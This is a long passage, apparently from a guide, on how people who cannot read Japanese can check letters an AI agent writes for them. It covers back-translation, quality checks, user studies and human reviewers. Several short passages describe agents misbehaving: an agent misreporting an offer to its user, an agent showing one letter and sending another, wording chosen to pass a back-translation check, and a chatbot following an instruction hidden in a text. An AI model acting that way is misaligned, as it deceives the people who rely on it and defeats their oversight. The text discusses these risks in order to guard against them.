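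Barring a topic prevents the agent from giving away a secret or starting an argument, but it may leave a reasonable question unanswered. A landlord, for example, might take silence about the rent as a refusal or, worse, as consent, so the agent needs a safe reply for barred topics. Where possible, the principal should also keep sensitive information from the agent.

Requiring sign-off for promises causes delay, and it protects only a principal who knows what they are approving. If the agent has misread the landlord's offer, its summary will be wrong too. The request should include the landlord's full message and the proposed reply so that somebody else can check them. Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues rated the seriousness of needless requests for permission at only 1.93 out of 5, which suggests erring on the side of asking. But a principal who receives ten requests a day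 may start approving them without thinking.

Telling the recipient that an AI wrote the message may make them take it less seriously, or tempt them to push the agent for concessions. But it also makes them more likely to question something odd. A general warning about mistakes probably has little legal value, because it doesn't identify which statements to doubt. Stating what the agent cannot agree to is more useful, because the recipient then has little excuse for relying on such an agreement.

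### A mandate for the tenant in Osaka

The tenant wants the broken heater repaired and does not want to reopen the lease. A translator has prepared the sentences in rules 8 and 9.

1. Ask my landlord to repair or replace the heater. Write to nobody else and about nothing else.
2. You may say that the heater came with the flat, that it stopped working on 3 December 2026 and that the room is very cold at night.
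3. The heater is the wall unit that also cools the room. Call it *eakon*, never *sutōbu*.
4. Use only numbers from this mandate or the landlord's messages. Write them in digits, with years in the Western calendar.
5. You may agree to a repair visit on a Saturday, or after 17:00 on a weekday.
6. Do not discuss the rent, the deposit, the lease, who caused the fault, or my job, health, income or visa.
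7. Ask me before you accept, promise, admit or cancel anything else. Show me the landlord's full message and your draft.
8. If these rules prevent you from answering, send only this: "I need to check this and will reply within seven days."
9. Begin every message with this: "An AI system writes these messages because I cannot read Japanese. It can arrange a repair visit. It cannot agree to a payment or change the lease. Only a document that I sign can do that."

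Rule 3 matters because a *sutōbu* is a free-standing stove, which the landlord might assume belongs to the tenant. The tenant's email program can add the notice in rule 9 automatically and block messages to anyone but the landlord. Rules 3, 6 and 7 work only if the agent obeys them, so someone who reads Japanese should check the first few messages. The tenant should also ask the landlord to reply accepting the notice, so that it becomes an agreed procedure rather than a one-sided warning.

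Suppose the landlord writes that a fitter can install a new unit on Saturday at 10:00 if the rent goes up by ¥3,000 a month from April. Rule 5 allows the agent to accept the visit, but rule 6 stops it from mentioning the rent. An agent that obeyed both might reply only that Saturday at 10:00 is fine. The landlord could take that as agreement to an increase of ¥36,000 a year. The notice would help the tenant, but there would probably still be an argument.

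The tenant can close the gap with a tenth rule that tells the agent to send only the sentence in rule 8 if the landlord attaches any condition to a visit. The extra caution could leave the tenant in a cold flat for several more nights. Mittal and colleagues recommend dry runs for consequential tasks, and a dry run would probably have exposed the gap before the first letter went out. The tenant wouldn't need to read Japanese to invent a few replies from the landlord and see which ones the agent answers freely and which ones it holds back.

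## Back-translation and what it can and cannot show

A dry run shows the tenant how the agent tends to behave, but not whether a particular letter to the landlord means what it should. The obvious way to check without learning Japanese is to back-translate the letter into English. This is quick, costs almost nothing and catches real mistakes. But it misses some mistakes and flags some correct text, and the tenant usually can't tell from the English alone when either has happened.

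### The procedure

Questionnaire translators have used back-translation for more than fifty years, and most of the rules come from them. Bundgaard and Brøgger (2018), in *Don't fix bad translations*, describe the usual sequence. One translator produces the translation, another turns it back without seeing the original, and somebody compares the two versions and corrects the translation. For a message from an AI agent, the steps become:

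1. Before reading anything the agent has written, list in English the points the message must make. This list takes the place of an original.
2. Have the agent write the message. Copy the exact text that will go out, not a version the agent shows in conversation.
3. Paste the text into a separate translation system, in a new session, without the list or any background. Ask for a literal translation that keeps mistakes and odd wording.
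4. Compare the result with the list. Check every number, date, name and "not", who has to do what, and every condition or promise. Look for anything the message adds or leaves out.
5. If the meaning differs, reword that point in shorter, plainer English, have the agent redo the message, and back-translate all of it again.
6. After two or three failed attempts, take the message to someone who can read it.

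The separate system in step 3 must not see the list because a translator who knows what a text ought to mean may write that instead of what is there. Translators also tend to correct mistakes. Either Bundgaard or Brøgger once had to translate a Danish patient questionnaire back into English, with no explanation of why. The Danish contained mistakes, such as the equivalent of "whether the information was credibility". A translator new to back-translation would have written correct English, and nobody would have learned that the version for patients was wrong.

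The World Health Organization's guidance, which Bundgaard and Brøgger criticise, asks for back-translations to convey equivalent concepts instead of equivalent wording. Literal versions can cause needless worry. Japanese requests often begin with *otesū o okake shimasu ga*, an ordinary "sorry to trouble you". Word for word, it is closer to "although I cause you trouble", which could alarm a tenant who has told the agent not to discuss who caused the fault. When a phrase looks strange, the tenant can also ask for a natural version.

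Step 6 limits the number of attempts because each new one gives a mistake another chance to go undetected. Suppose the agent doesn't know the right Japanese term and gets every version wrong, and the comparison catches each wrong version 70% of the time. The chance that at least one of three versions passes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

### Results that mislead

Back-translation can hide some mistakes. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) describes an online system that turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese *melharuco para o tat*, then turned that back into "tit for tat". A user who knew no Portuguese would have seen a perfect result.

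Human translators can hide mistakes in the same way. *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) gives the example of the statement "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German version used *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more than a low mood. The back-translation read "low and depressed", and nothing in the English looked wrong.

Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad. Somers had a system translate "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian, and the result was acceptable apart from a possible gender error. The back-translation was "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Behr and Hanke give a milder example, in which "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation". Someone comparing the two might waste time on a difference that does not matter.

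In Behr and Hanke's third example, back-translation revealed a mistake. A question about charities mentioned "campaigning", which the German translator rendered as *Wahlkampf*. That word means only "election campaigning", and the back-translator translated it that way. Back-translation works best on this kind of mistake, where the translation has plainly changed a word's meaning and the back-translator renders the new meaning faithfully.

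Tone is much harder to recover. *Eakon ga kowareta* and *eakon ga kowaremashita* both mean that the air conditioner has broken, but the first is how you would tell a friend and could sound curt in a letter to a landlord. English verbs do not mark this difference, so both sentences come back the same. A phrase can also have a conventional meaning that differs from its literal one. If the tenant replies to an offer with "I'll think about it", the agent might write *kentō shimasu*. This comes back as "I will consider it", but a Japanese landlord may take it as a polite no.

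An ambiguous original causes a similar problem. Suppose the tenant writes "The heater should be working by Friday" and means it as a demand. Japanese has separate words for two senses of "should", *hazu* for what the writer expects and *beki* for what ought to happen. If the agent picks *hazu*, the landlord will think the tenant is predicting that the heater will work by Friday, and may see no need to act. Since *hazu* normally translates back as "should", the back-translation would match the tenant's sentence exactly.

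The tenant could avoid this by writing "Please repair the heater by Friday". It also helps to ask the back-translation system how polite the message is and what else each sentence could mean, though the tenant has to take the answers on trust.

### How many mistakes get through

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how strongly a clean back-translation suggests that a message is right. Suppose 8% of an agent's messages are wrong, and back-translation catches 70% of those but also flags 10% of the good messages. The table applies these rates to 1,000 messages. Its last column shows the results if the agent and the back-translation system share a blind spot that cuts the catch rate to 30%.

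| | Catches 70% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages flagged | 56 | 24 |
| Wrong messages passed | 24 | 56 |
| Good messages flagged | 92 | 92 |
| Good messages passed | 828 | 828 |
| Share of passed messages that are wrong | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Share of flagged messages that are wrong | 38% | 21% |

If a share p of messages are wrong, and the check catches a share c of the wrong messages and flags a share f of the good ones, then the share of passed messages that are wrong is p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

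At a 70% catch rate, a message that passes the check is about a third as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one. The remaining 2.8% chance of error may still be too high for a letter that could lead to the tenant losing the flat. Most flagged messages are good, so the tenant shouldn't conclude from one flagged message that the agent is incompetent.

With the shared blind spot, the check barely helps. Of the messages that pass, 6.3% are wrong, compared with 8% of all messages. The tenant can't notice this, because each of the 56 wrong messages that pass comes with a back-translation that looks right, and the blind spot lowers the number of alarms only from 148 to 116 per thousand messages.

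If the back-translation system is weak in the language and makes 40% of good messages look wrong, only 13% of the flagged messages are actually wrong. A tenant who gets that many false alarms may well start to ignore the flags.

### More confidence, but not better messages

Zouhar and colleagues tested how people use back-translations. They showed 52 English speakers screenshots of web forms, such as a hotel booking page with a special request already filled in. The participants had to write each request in their own words for a system that translated it into Czech or Estonian.

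In some scenes, participants saw a back-translation as they worked. In others, they saw suggested paraphrases, red highlighting on words the system had probably mistranslated, a combination of these aids, or no aid. They could reword the request as often as they liked before rating their trust in the translation from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian then judged the translations from the 2,486 completed scenes.

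Participants were about 0.6 points more confident when they had a back-translation. The overall quality of their translations was less than 0.1 points higher, a difference that chance could explain.

Someone who has checked a message has good reason to be more confident in it, even if the check left the wording unchanged. But that confidence is useful only if it is higher for good translations than for bad ones. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between confidence and overall quality was just 0.14.

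The participants' edits help explain why quality did not improve. In almost 69% of scenes, the researchers found no complete earlier wording to compare with the final one. In the remaining scenes with back-translation as the only aid, rewording brought the translation 0.33 points closer to what the participant had typed, but moved the typed text 0.24 points further from the original request. People were partly giving up what they had set out to say to get something the system could translate. Zouhar and colleagues caution that some raters may have counted harmless rewording as a change of meaning.

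Some edits improved the translation and others made it worse. One participant typed "I teach my son English", and the system translated "English" as the Czech word for an Englishman. Changing it to "English language" fixed the problem. Another participant asked which documents they would need if their ID "has expired". The system translated this correctly, but the participant then changed the phrase to "is out of date". The new Czech version had a grammatical mistake and suggested that the ID had become obsolete.

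The translations averaged 4.19 out of 5 for overall quality, which left little room for improvement. The translation systems also date from around 2020, and the back-translations came from systems of the same design as the ones they were checking. The experiment is better evidence about rewording a message than about deciding whether to send it. A tenant who responds to a worrying back-translation by finding a Japanese reader may benefit more from the method than one who keeps editing until the English looks right.

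### What survey researchers found

Survey researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because they need a question to mean the same thing in every country. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) did much to popularize the method. Brislin had 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam translate or back-translate six essays in ten languages. Translation quality depended on the language, the subject and the difficulty of the text.

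Brislin concluded that researchers could show two versions to be equivalent by studying how people responded to each, and he did not treat a matching back-translation as proof. Dept, in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, complains that people often forget Brislin also described the method's shortcomings. Ozolins, Hale and colleagues, in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research*, find that health researchers often adopt back-translation uncritically and fail to document how they did it.

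Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, tested the method using records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. She had more people repeat the official comparison of the original questions with the back-translations, and they did not consistently flag the same problems. She also had native speakers check the translations themselves. Back-translation found some real problems, but it also raised quite a number of false alarms and left many problems hidden.

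The disagreement between judges matters for a principal working alone. Even with a perfect back-translation, the principal has to decide whether "low" is close enough to "downhearted", and another careful person may decide differently. People agree more easily about a rent figure or a missing "not", so the comparison is more dependable for those.

In *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015) tested back-translation and expert committees by producing four French versions of an English health questionnaire, one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. Fifteen bilingual people compared the versions with the original and ranked those with a committee best. Back-translation had only a moderate effect. *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire* reports a similar result from a Swedish project,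 where the expert committee found the problems of meaning that back-translation missed.

Epstein and colleagues also randomly assigned the four versions to more than 4,000 patients with arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes. The statistical properties of the answers were much the same across versions. Small flaws in wording may therefore do little harm to a questionnaire, where researchers combine many answers from many people. But one wrong word in a single letter to a landlord can change what the tenant has agreed to.

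Researchers who still use back-translation often combine it with other checks. In *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric validation of the Chinese version*, a study of a questionnaire on empathy fatigue, two people who had not seen the original translated the Chinese back. Six experts then reviewed the wording, and thirty intensive-care nurses tried out the questionnaire. A hospital could run similar checks on its standard instructions, but few tenants could do so for a letter.

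### Does a good round trip mean a good translation?

Somers tested whether back-translation could help people choose a translation system. He had five free online systems translate four texts of about 100 sentences each and then translate the results back. He scored both directions with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference text. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.04, so a good round trip did not predict a good outward translation. He then compared three easy texts with three hard ones on a single system, where the correlation was −0.31, and concluded that round trips were useless.

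Somers attributed this to the systems of the time, which replaced words one by one when they could not analyse a sentence. Translating back then restored the original words even if the translation in between was gibberish, and BLEU rewards matching words. A second automatic measure gave correlations of 0.61 and 0.59. Somers thought these too weak to be useful, though they are well above zero. He acknowledged that human ratings might have given a different result.

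Modern language models rarely translate word by word, and the later evidence is more favourable to back-translation. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had three language models, each with and without extended reasoning, translate English passages into seven widely used languages and back. Another model scored the results. The ranking of the six versions by score had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer.

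This answers part of Somers's objection, since it suggests that round trips can now help people choose a model. But the evidence is a correlation across only six versions, and LMArena users judge answers of every kind, not just translations. More importantly for the tenant, a method that ranks models correctly over hundreds of passages can still be wrong about one letter.

Skorobogat and colleagues also looked for mistakes that disappear when the text is translated back. They translated a separate set of idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone through several languages in turn. Stronger models often kept awkward wording on the way back because they were told to translate faithfully, which supports asking for a literal translation. But this evidence comes from the researchers' own reading of examples. Their statistical test compares some round-trip scores with others, so it could not reveal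 a mistake that every round trip hides. They accept that a good result can still hide awkward phrasing or the wrong level of formality.

Back-translation helps less with less widely used languages. In the same study, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97% of the time on routes through widely used languages, but only 59% of the time on the African and South American routes, which included Amharic, Quechua and Guarani. The next-best model passed 32% of the time on those routes. Each route went through four languages before returning to English, so a single round trip would do better. The low scores show that back-translation can reveal serious problems, but for a particular message, the principal would not know which translation step had failed. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models in 29 languages, has the same limitation because its scores combine translation quality in both directions.

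### Who should run the return trip

*M-GATE* has the model translate each sentence back in a separate request with no context. This is necessary even with an honest model, because an agent that translates its own message back in the same conversation can still see the tenant's instructions. It can write excellent English from those instructions without relying much on the Japanese, and a more capable agent will do so more convincingly. The tenant would then be comparing their instructions with a paraphrase of them.

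A disloyal agent could supply a false back-translation. In the negotiation experiments by Pan and colleagues, one agent misreported the other side's offer to its own user. The tenant should therefore choose the back-translation system, preferably one from a different company than the agent's, and paste in the text themselves. If the agent can save drafts but not send them, the tenant can copy the letter from the drafts folder for back-translation and then send that same draft. An agent that can send letters itself could show the tenant one letter and send another.

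This means giving the letter to a second company, so the tenant should first replace names and account numbers with placeholders. A dedicated translation program may be safer than a chatbot, which might follow an instruction hidden in the Japanese, such as a request to leave out a paragraph. The tenant can also test the system beforehand by having another program translate "I agree to the increase" and "I do not agree to the increase" into Japanese, then pasting in each result separately to see whether the two come back as opposites.

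Using a separate system for the back-translation makes it much harder for the agent to misreport what it wrote, but the agent still chooses the Japanese wording. If it expects a back-translation, it could pick wording that will look harmless in English, such as *hazu* where the tenant wanted a demand. The back-translation would be accurate, but the tenant would still need someone who reads Japanese to explain why the landlord had not called a repairer.

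## Comparing the checks a principal can run alone

A back-translation gives the tenant in Osaka a second English text, but the tenant still has to decide whether its differences from the original matter. Quality estimation, error highlights, AI-written explanations and question-and-answer checks provide part of that judgment. All four compare a message with an original, so an agent that composes its own letters should write an English draft first. The tenant can correct the draft, and then the checks only need to show whether the Japanese matches it.

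### One message, four checks

In this invented example, the draft includes "Please do not enter the flat while I am out". The Japanese should end in *hairanaide kudasai* ("please do not enter"), but the agent has written *haitte kudasai* ("please enter").

Quality estimation uses a model to predict how good a translation is without a correct translation to compare it with. Developers train the model on translations that people have scored. The tenant pastes in the English and the Japanese and gets a score, perhaps 0.78 out of 1. The score doesn't show where the problem is, and one missing "not" may barely lower the score of an otherwise good letter.

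Error highlights mark the words that a model flags as wrong, often using colour to show severity. The tenant might see *haitte kudasai* in red. The highlight is in the right place, but the tenant doesn't know what the words mean.

For an AI-written explanation, a language model writes an English description of the translation, such as "The Japanese invites the landlord in while the tenant is out, but the English forbids this." The tenant can act on that at once. But if the model misses the mistake, it may write "The translation is accurate and polite", which sounds just as convincing.

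A question-and-answer check compares answers drawn from the original message with answers to the same questions drawn from its back-translation. Suppose a tenant checks the question "May the landlord enter while the tenant is out?" and the answer is "no" in the English draft but "yes" in the back-translation. The tenant can see where the mistake is and what it would lead to.

### Where the questions come from

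*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) automates the question-and-answer check. A language model splits the original sentence into simple facts, and a second program discards any fact that the sentence doesn't support. Another language model writes about three questions per sentence and answers each one twice, from the original and from the back-translation. The score is the similarity between the two answers, measured for example by counting shared words, averaged over all the questions.

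In one of their test sentences, 2,692 of 7,162 patients had an underlying health condition and 4,470 had none. The researchers swapped the two groups in the Spanish. The back-translation still contained all the numbers, so someone skimming it could easily have missed the swap. But when asked how many patients had a condition, the model answered 2,692 from the original and 4,470 from the back-translation.

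The check relies on back-translation because the model was worse at comparing answers across two languages. Ki and colleagues expected a good translation system to hide few mistakes when translating back. To test this, they asked GPT-4 whether it could still identify serious planted errors in the back-translations. It could not in about 10% to 13% of cases, depending on the type of error. If the back-translation turns *haitte kudasai* into "do not enter", both answers will be "no" and the tenant will see nothing wrong.

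The check is also weak at finding additions, because its questions come from the original. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, translations with a serious addition scored 0.81 on average, almost the same as the 0.82 for translations with a harmless synonym. Translations that reversed or changed a key word scored 0.48. This is a particular problem with an agent, which might add a promise, so the tenant should also ask some questions about the back-translation alone, such as "What does this letter promise?" and "What does it accept?"

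Reading the answers is better than relying on the score. For translations with naturally occurring errors, the average score was 0.74 when the errors were trivial and 0.69 when they were critical, a gap far too small to show whether a single letter is safe.

### Physicians and Chinese discharge instructions

A check should lead to appropriate reliance: accepting good output and rejecting bad output. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two checks with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese.

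They then judged the same sentences again with help. Thirty saw a quality estimate, converted into one of three verbal labels, and 35 saw a back-translation, also from Google Translate. Bilingual physicians had found 13 of the 28 translations inadequate. That proportion is high because the researchers chose sentences that were likely to cause errors.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. Participants rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. A correct decision made with confidence c earned c/5 of a point and a wrong one lost c/5, so confident mistakes lowered the score more than unsure ones. The score was the average multiplied by 100, and could range from −100 to 100.

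Quality estimates raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation it went from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that chance could explain.

The gain from quality estimates is hard to interpret because the measure can't separate better judgement from higher confidence. A physician who gets 17 of the 28 decisions right, always with a confidence of 3, scores 12.9. The same decisions with a confidence of 5 score 21.4. Anyone who is right more often than wrong can raise their score just by being more confident, even about their mistakes.

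Physicians caught the dangerous translations much more often with a back-translation than with a quality estimate. One sentence told the patient how often to take two antibiotics, and its Chinese translation could have caused serious harm. With a back-translation, 94% of physicians rejected it, compared with 53% of those with a quality estimate. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. Neither check helped much with a warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin, whose translation carried a milder risk. Only 31% rejected it with a back-translation and 23% with a quality estimate.

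The quality model's mistakes help explain this, because a physician who could not read Chinese had little reason to overrule it. The model gave its best label, that the meaning was consistent with the source, to 14 translations, 4 of which were inadequate. It also gave that label to 2 of the 9 translations that could have caused moderate or worse harm.

But physicians with quality estimates did better on the adequate translations. Back-translation may have made some physicians too cautious. A sentence about a patient fainting "after getting an IV placed" came back as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." That English would worry a careful reader even if the Chinese was sound. The quality model labelled the translation consistent.

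### Four checks on Spanish messages

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared all four kinds of help in one experiment. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and excluded one who failed the attention checks. Participants saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer. Half of the translations were safe. Each person decided first without help and then with one type of check.

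| Check | Correct before | Correct with check | Safe messages accepted | Unsafe messages caught | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| AI explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

The question table, which set out the questions and both sets of answers, produced the most correct decisions, but its users were ahead before they saw it. Back-translation improved decisions by 11.3 percentage points and the question table by 10.6, and chance could explain the difference between their final results. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), in a short review of this research, reports that back-translation produced the largest gain.

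People were better at confirming good messages than at spotting bad ones. Without help, they caught 51% of the unsafe messages, about the same as chance. Even with the question table, they would have shared 31% of the unsafe messages.

Ki and colleagues count a switch from a right decision to a wrong one as over-reliance on the check. Explanations caused the most over-reliance, in 48 of 360 decisions, but mainly by making participants needlessly cautious. In 31 of the 48, participants held back a safe message, which usually only causes a delay. In the other 17, they made the more dangerous mistake of deciding to share an unsafe message. The other checks each caused between 12 and 16 switches of this second kind.

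Participants could not easily tell which check helped them most. They rated explanations, back-translations and question tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. They rated highlights the least helpful and the most mentally demanding. One participant complained that the highlighted Spanish words came with no explanation of what they meant.

The experiment probably overstates how well back-translation and the question table work. GPT-4o inserted errors into human translations in Spanish, and Google Translate then translated them back. Because Google Translate had not made the original errors, it was unlikely to make matching ones that would hide them. Most of the unsafe messages also contained a reversed or changed key word, the kind of error that back-translation reveals best.

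### Why the studies seem to disagree

In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, participants wrote messages, and back-translation raised only their confidence. In the other two experiments, people decided whether to use an existing message. Back-translation can therefore stop a bad message from being sent even when it doesn't improve the wording.

How well back-translation works also depends on how severe the error is. The physicians used it well when the Chinese was badly wrong but not when the error was milder. Most of the translations in Zouhar and colleagues' study were good, so there were fewer serious errors to catch.

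The language probably explains why back-translation helped overall in Spanish but not in Chinese. Martos and colleagues found AI translation much weaker in Chinese than in Spanish, and if the translation back into English is also weak, it makes good messages look bad. English speakers can also recognise some Spanish words, which may have helped them use the checks.

The systems are old as well. Mehandru and colleagues used a quality model from 2021, and Ki and colleagues generated explanations with Llama 3, from 2024. Current models would probably produce better explanations and fewer misleading back-translations. They would also produce better translations, but the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

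### What newer models change

No published study appears to have repeated either experiment with the models of 2026, but *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI checkers, including newer models, with professional linguists at finding errors in translations from English into Russian. xCOMET-XXL, the model that produced the highlights in the Spanish experiment, found 33.5% of the errors that the linguists had marked as serious. GPT-5.4 found 45% to 50% with five existing or adapted prompts. A system that combined three models found 82%, compared with 65% for another linguist.

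The weak result for highlights in the Spanish experiment was therefore partly due to an old model. But a tenant who simply asks a chatbot to look for mistakes is more likely to get the 50% version than the 82% one. Better detection also doesn't help the tenant understand a highlighted Japanese word.

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found both human and AI error marking unreliable in most settings across three datasets, one covering 70 language pairs. In one test of agreement about missing text, scored from 0 to 1, pairs of human experts scored 0.36, the best model scored 0.30 with the experts, and the other three models scored 0.06 to 0.15. Models also struggled to notice translations in the wrong language, such as the Kyrgyz that one model produced instead of Kazakh. Stronger models were available in 2026, but the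 disagreement between human experts suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the task.

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent user study. Its 45 participants received English translations of French speech and could spend points to have a professional redo any sentence. Another AI system then used the result to answer a question. Highlights raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 70%, but average scores fell from 46.9 to 38.5 because people had too many sentences redone. With only 15 people in each group, these figures are rough.

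Over the 16 rounds, participants with better French learned where the system tended to fail. Those with only basic French did not, and began sending more sentences to the professional to be safe. The tenant in Osaka probably can't count on learning the agent's weaknesses through practice either.

### Which check to use

| Message | Check to run alone | When to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine and easy to correct | Back-translation | A number, date or request has changed |
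| An arrangement with conditions or a "not" | Question-and-answer check, with extra questions about promises | Any answer differs in substance |
| A long letter in a widely used language | Explanation from a separate, current model | It identifies a plausible serious error |
| One of hundreds of similar messages | Quality estimation | Its score is among the lowest |
| Serious and permanent consequences | None is enough | Until an expert has read it |

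When asking for an explanation, the tenant should have the model quote each doubtful passage, translate it literally and describe what a reader might do as a result. The tenant can then compare these details with the draft instead of relying on a verdict alone. A warning is a good reason to hold a letter, but the tenant should give an all-clear little weight when deciding whether to send it. Highlights are worth using only if they come with the same details.

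Quality estimation suits an organisation that needs to decide which messages an expert should read first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this approach on AI translations from Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts. Sending the 20% of translations with the worst back-translation scores for review would have caught 67.1% of the major errors. A simpler score, which needed no back-translation, did slightly better. With either score, about a third of the major errors would have gone unreviewed.

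The tenant could also use both the question table and the explanation, and hold the letter if either raises a concern. If the two checks missed errors independently, at the rates in the Spanish experiment, only 10% of bad messages would pass both. But 40% of good messages would fail at least one, and two AI systems may well miss the same mistakes.

Suppose again that 80 of an agent's 1,000 messages are wrong, and that the principal judges them as those participants did. As a rough estimate, the principal would send 39 wrong messages and hold back 246 good ones with no check, 30 and 179 with back-translation, and 25 and 140 with the question table. About one in 32 of the messages sent after using the question table would still be wrong. The tenant might accept that risk when arranging a repair visit, but a letter giving notice on the flat should wait until someone who reads Japanese has checked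 it.

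## Trusted intermediaries

A trusted intermediary is a person or separate AI system that can read the message and checks it for the principal. The tenant in Osaka could pay a translator, ask a bilingual friend, show the letter to a Japanese neighbour or paste it into another company's AI system.

| Reader | Cost | Speed | Good at catching | Likely to miss | Whose interest it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
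| Professional translator | Highest | Hours to days | Changed meanings, omissions, wrong terms | Legal or medical effects outside their field | The client's, though translators also sell reviews |
| Bilingual colleague or relative | A favour | Minutes, if they are free | Plain changes of meaning | Specialist terms, small omissions | Usually the principal's, unless they have a stake in the matter |
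| Native reader who sees only the output | Low | Minutes | Odd or rude wording, contradictions | Fluent mistakes and omissions | Uncertain, since a neighbour may know the landlord |
| Second AI system | Almost nothing | Seconds | Reversed meanings, changed figures | Tone, and mistakes the agent also makes | Its provider's |

A translator's financial interest matters most when you are deciding whether to hire one. In *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter describes advising a client against AI interpreting for an event, and later hearing of another organiser whose AI interpreting had garbled names and places. The advice may well have been right, but the post also calls such explanations "good business". It is better to decide whether a letter needs a reader before consulting someone who charges to read it.

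### What training adds

The best evidence on human intermediaries comes from hospital interpreters. They work aloud and quickly, so they probably make more mistakes than someone reading a letter. In a 2012 study covered by the review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, Flores and colleagues analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted at 20 visits, and untrained people, such as relatives or staff, interpreted at 27. The other 10 had no interpreter.

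The researchers counted 1,884 errors, of which 18% could have affected the patient's care. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with untrained interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. By that measure, using an untrained interpreter was no safer than having none, but the figures show how serious the errors were, not how many occurred per visit.

Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, against 33 for those with less. About 2% of the better-trained group's errors could have affected care, compared with 12% of the other group's. Years of experience made no such difference, so the tenant should ask a reader about training before experience. Job titles can mislead. *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada* explains that an interpreter who has only passed an employer's screening test does not count as certified under the Canadian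 standard.

Training reduced wrong or invented words more than it reduced omissions. Wrong or invented words made up 14% of professionals' errors and 32% of untrained interpreters' errors, while omissions made up more than 40% of both. So even a professional reader should see the list of points the tenant drew up for back-translation.

The intermediary can work remotely. According to HospiMedica's *Trained Medical Interpreters Can Reduce Treatment Errors*, a 2015 study found that professional interpreters got 23% of passages wrong by video and 25% wrong in person, compared with 54% for untrained interpreters.

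Relatives bring other problems. AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety site, cites the case of an 11-year-old who interpreted at a sibling's appointment and made 58 errors, 84% of which could have affected care. Parents may also avoid subjects such as domestic violence when a child is interpreting. If a relative is the only option, *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* recommends one who does not live with the patient, because such a relative is less likely to add things. A flatmate who already knows about the heater might likewise read what they expect into the letter.

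### A reader who sees only the output

A Japanese neighbour who can't see the tenant's draft can still catch many translation errors. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators mark errors in 124 sentences machine-translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The translators saw only the Portuguese at first, and a week later they saw the English too. The researchers judged that 325 of the 333 errors (98%) were detectable from the Portuguese alone. In a passage about the Great Wall of China, for instance, one system had used three different words for "wall", including the word for the wall of a room.

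The 98% is what a reader could find, but an individual reader may find much less. In the 41 sentences from a single system, one translator marked 6 errors without seeing the English and 17 with it. The four translators also knew English well, which probably helped them guess what the original said.

The eight undetectable errors were mostly serious. One translation turned a "steep" mountain ridge into an "incredible" one. Another dropped a sentence about buyers needing an account to bid in an auction. Both read well, and an agent that writes fluent Japanese could easily make the same kind of mistake.

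The tenant can make up for what the neighbour lacks. If they share a language, the neighbour should first explain, without seeing the draft, what the letter asks for, promises and says about money. The tenant compares that explanation with the draft, then shows the neighbour the draft to check for anything missing or added.

### How translators, courts and diplomats check each other

ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires a second person to compare every translation with its source, a step it calls "revision". A "review" is an optional reading of the translation alone, so a principal who orders a review may get the weaker check.

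In legal proceedings, a party can bring a check interpreter, who listens to the official interpreter and alerts the party's lawyer to mistakes. The lawyer can then object while everyone still remembers what the witness said. At the Tokyo war crimes trial of 1946 to 1948, Japanese American monitors corrected the Japanese interpreters, and a Language Arbitration Board ruled on disputed translations.

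In diplomacy, each side usually brings its own interpreter, who translates its words into the other language. The interpreter knows what their side wants to say, and the other side's interpreter can catch mistakes. But Menelik had an interpreter at Wuchale, and the treaty was still signed with a mismatch between its Amharic and Italian texts. Someone loyal to the principal also has to compare the final texts clause by clause.

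### When two checkers miss the same errors

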